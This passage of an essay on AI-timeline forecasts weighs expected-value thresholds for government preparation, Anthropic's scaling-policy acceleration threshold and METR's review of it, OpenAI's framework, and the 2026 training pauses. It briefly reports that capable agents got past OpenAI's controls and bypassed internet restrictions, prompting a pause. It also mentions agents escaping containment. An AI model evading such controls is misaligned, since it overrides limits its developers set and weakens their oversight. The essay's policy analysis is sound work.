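He agreed with titotal about robust plans but thought the advice was hard to apply without numbers. "Extreme uncertainty" could mean giving AGI an equal chance in each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to company staff who expect it very soon. These imply quite different plans. Zvi reached a similar position after METR's report. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 arrival would allow, or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027.

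titotal's own critique is good evidence for publishing the models. He could find the bug in the code only because the forecasters had released it, and they paid him and another critic $500 each for their corrections. Nobody can debug an unstated intuition. The case for publishing a single headline date is much weaker, since the date is what newspapers repeat and the part of the forecast that people can least easily check.

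### What a decision needs

A government can often decide whether to prepare without knowing the median date for the trigger. Suppose that preparing costs 1 and would avert a loss of 20 if the trigger came before the government next reviews its plans. If the chance of the trigger coming that soon is *p*, preparing averts an expected loss of 20*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 5%.

All three of the AI Futures Project's August forecasts gave automated coding at least a 10% chance of arriving by the end of June 2027, even though their medians were more than two years apart. If the next review were at that date, each forecast would justify preparing for automated coding.

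In his "delayed" forecast of December 2025, Lifland's median was mid-2032, but he still gave automated coding a 10% chance by mid-2027. Given that 10% chance, an official would have been wrong to cancel the preparations because of the delay.

Other costs give other thresholds:

- If preparing costs 4, it pays above 20%.
- If it costs 10, it pays above 50%. Only here does the median settle the matter, since the government should prepare if the median date falls before the review.
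- If preparing costs 1 but would avert only half the loss, it pays above 10%.
- If preparing costs 1 and does a further 3 units of harm when the trigger doesn't come, it pays when 20*p* > 1 + 3(1 − *p*), or above about 17%.

The last case is the kind of action titotal warned about. Lifland's 10% would count against taking it, while Kokotajlo's August forecast, which probably gave around 30% by the end of June 2027, would count in favour. The forecasters' disagreement hardly matters for cheap and harmless preparations, but it does matter for expensive or risky ones, where weak evidence about dates is also most dangerous.

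### Commitments tied to measurements

A company can avoid committing itself to a date by promising to act when a measurement reaches some level. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published plan for managing severe risks. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
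2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by that point Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. After seeing the private version of the company's risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

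The disagreement is partly about measurement. The 2x threshold lies well inside METR's range of 1.3x to 3x. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Anthropic could reasonably argue that progress on messier work has been slower. Naam's data suggest the same, though they come from OpenAI and Google, not Anthropic.

The wording of the policy favours Cotra's reading, because it requires only that Anthropic *expect* a doubling and that automation be a *plausible* cause. METR also calls it an early-warning threshold, and waiting for proof would make the warning late. The calculation about preparing applies here too. If the safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm they prevent, a 50% chance that the threshold has been crossed is more than enough reason to put them in place.

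OpenAI set different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. AI reaches the "High" level when it helps as much as giving every researcher in 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it is a superhuman research scientist, or when a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this pace continues for several months. Three months at that pace would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these thresholds may have changed.

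Whoever sets a threshold also has to specify what it measures. Cotra calculates that the doubling at Anthropic requires software to improve about two to three times as fast. If experiments and labour matter equally, researchers' labour must then have become four to nine times as productive. After several months that multiple must be higher still, because the easier discoveries have already been made, and she roughly estimates it at 10x. One company could therefore report 2x, 3x or 10x and be correct each time. At 10x it would probably have passed OpenAI's "High" level, while at 2x it would be far from the fivefold pace that counts as "Critical".

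In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. Six months later, METR found that kind of acceleration.

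A company that measures itself against its own threshold therefore needs an outside check, even when its conclusions are right. The redacted report that METR published in November shows the public that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold, but it doesn't include enough information for anyone else to confirm this.

Better measurements would help. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide spending between staff and computing power, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how many defects people later find in AI's work. They don't think any single measure is enough. For example, a rise in both high-stakes decisions made by AI and defects in its work would be more worrying than either alone. They suggest reporting commercially sensitive figures confidentially to auditors or governments.

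Companies need forecasts even when their measurements are good, because safeguards take time to build. Suppose the amount by which AI's speed-up exceeds 1x keeps doubling every 3.3 months, its recent pace on the AI Futures Project's estimates. A company that wants safeguards ready at 2x must start building them at about 1.5x if they take three months. If the safeguards take a year, it must start at about 1.08x. No current method could distinguish that from no acceleration at all, so for slow preparations the company has to rely on a forecast of when it will reach the threshold.

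The promise may also be weak. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi calls the February 2026 version of the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He considers its most important soft commitments to be the regular risk reports, the published safety roadmap, and the requirement that senior figures approve large capability advances.

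### What the pauses did to the dates

The AI Futures Project assumes in its forecasts that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but in 2026 companies did. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI stopped more of the work on its most capable models in September, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

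The gap a pause creates between the expected date and the technically feasible one depends mostly on how long the pause lasts. An invented forecast gives the trigger a 40% chance by mid-2027 and a 60% chance by the end of the year if nobody slows down. A six-month halt at every leading company would reduce the end-of-year chance to about 40%. If such a halt is 30% likely, the expected figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. If the halt is equally likely but would last beyond 2027, the expected figure is 42%. A two-week pause would make almost no difference.

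The 2026 pauses were short, partial and confined to individual companies, so they probably delayed the trigger by weeks at most. Research that didn't need the paused training could continue, companies kept receiving chips, and rivals could carry on. Anthropic's pause fell within the year in which METR found that the company's progress had doubled. The pauses are better evidence that companies will stop briefly after an incident than that they would accept a long delay. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, while METR was still measuring the acceleration at his company.

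Pauses are also more likely if AI advances quickly. OpenAI stopped its work because capable agents had got past its controls, and more capable agents will probably cause more such incidents. A forecaster who wants an expected date should therefore assign a higher chance of a slowdown to simulations in which transformative AI arrives early than to the others. This would mainly reduce the probability of early dates.

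Some pauses don't clearly count as deliberate slowdowns. If a company can't train its best agents without them escaping, better containment is arguably a technical requirement, and the time spent on it belongs in the technical forecast. In November, Lifland and colleagues assumed only that there would be no *substantial* slowdown, which seems to allow for a two-week pause. Because they didn't say how long a substantial slowdown is, people could argue later about whether a missed date counts against them.

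### What a forecast should state

A forecast that people may use for decisions should give at least:

- the test for the milestone, and whether it has changed since the last forecast
- the probability of arrival by several fixed dates, including dates only a year or so away
- the model's result and the forecaster's adjustments as separate figures
- which stages rest on measurements and which on judgement
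- what length of slowdown would void the forecast, and how likely the forecaster thinks one is
- which results would change the forecast, in which direction, and when the next revision is due.

Lifland's August 2026 forecast for automated coding comes fairly close. He defined the milestone, gave a median and a range of dates, and explained why he departed from the model. A government would mainly have to add the chance of a slowdown. If it thought there was a 30% chance of a halt that would prevent automated coding before the end of June 2027, his 10% chance of arrival by then would fall to 7%, still enough to justify the preparations that cost 1.
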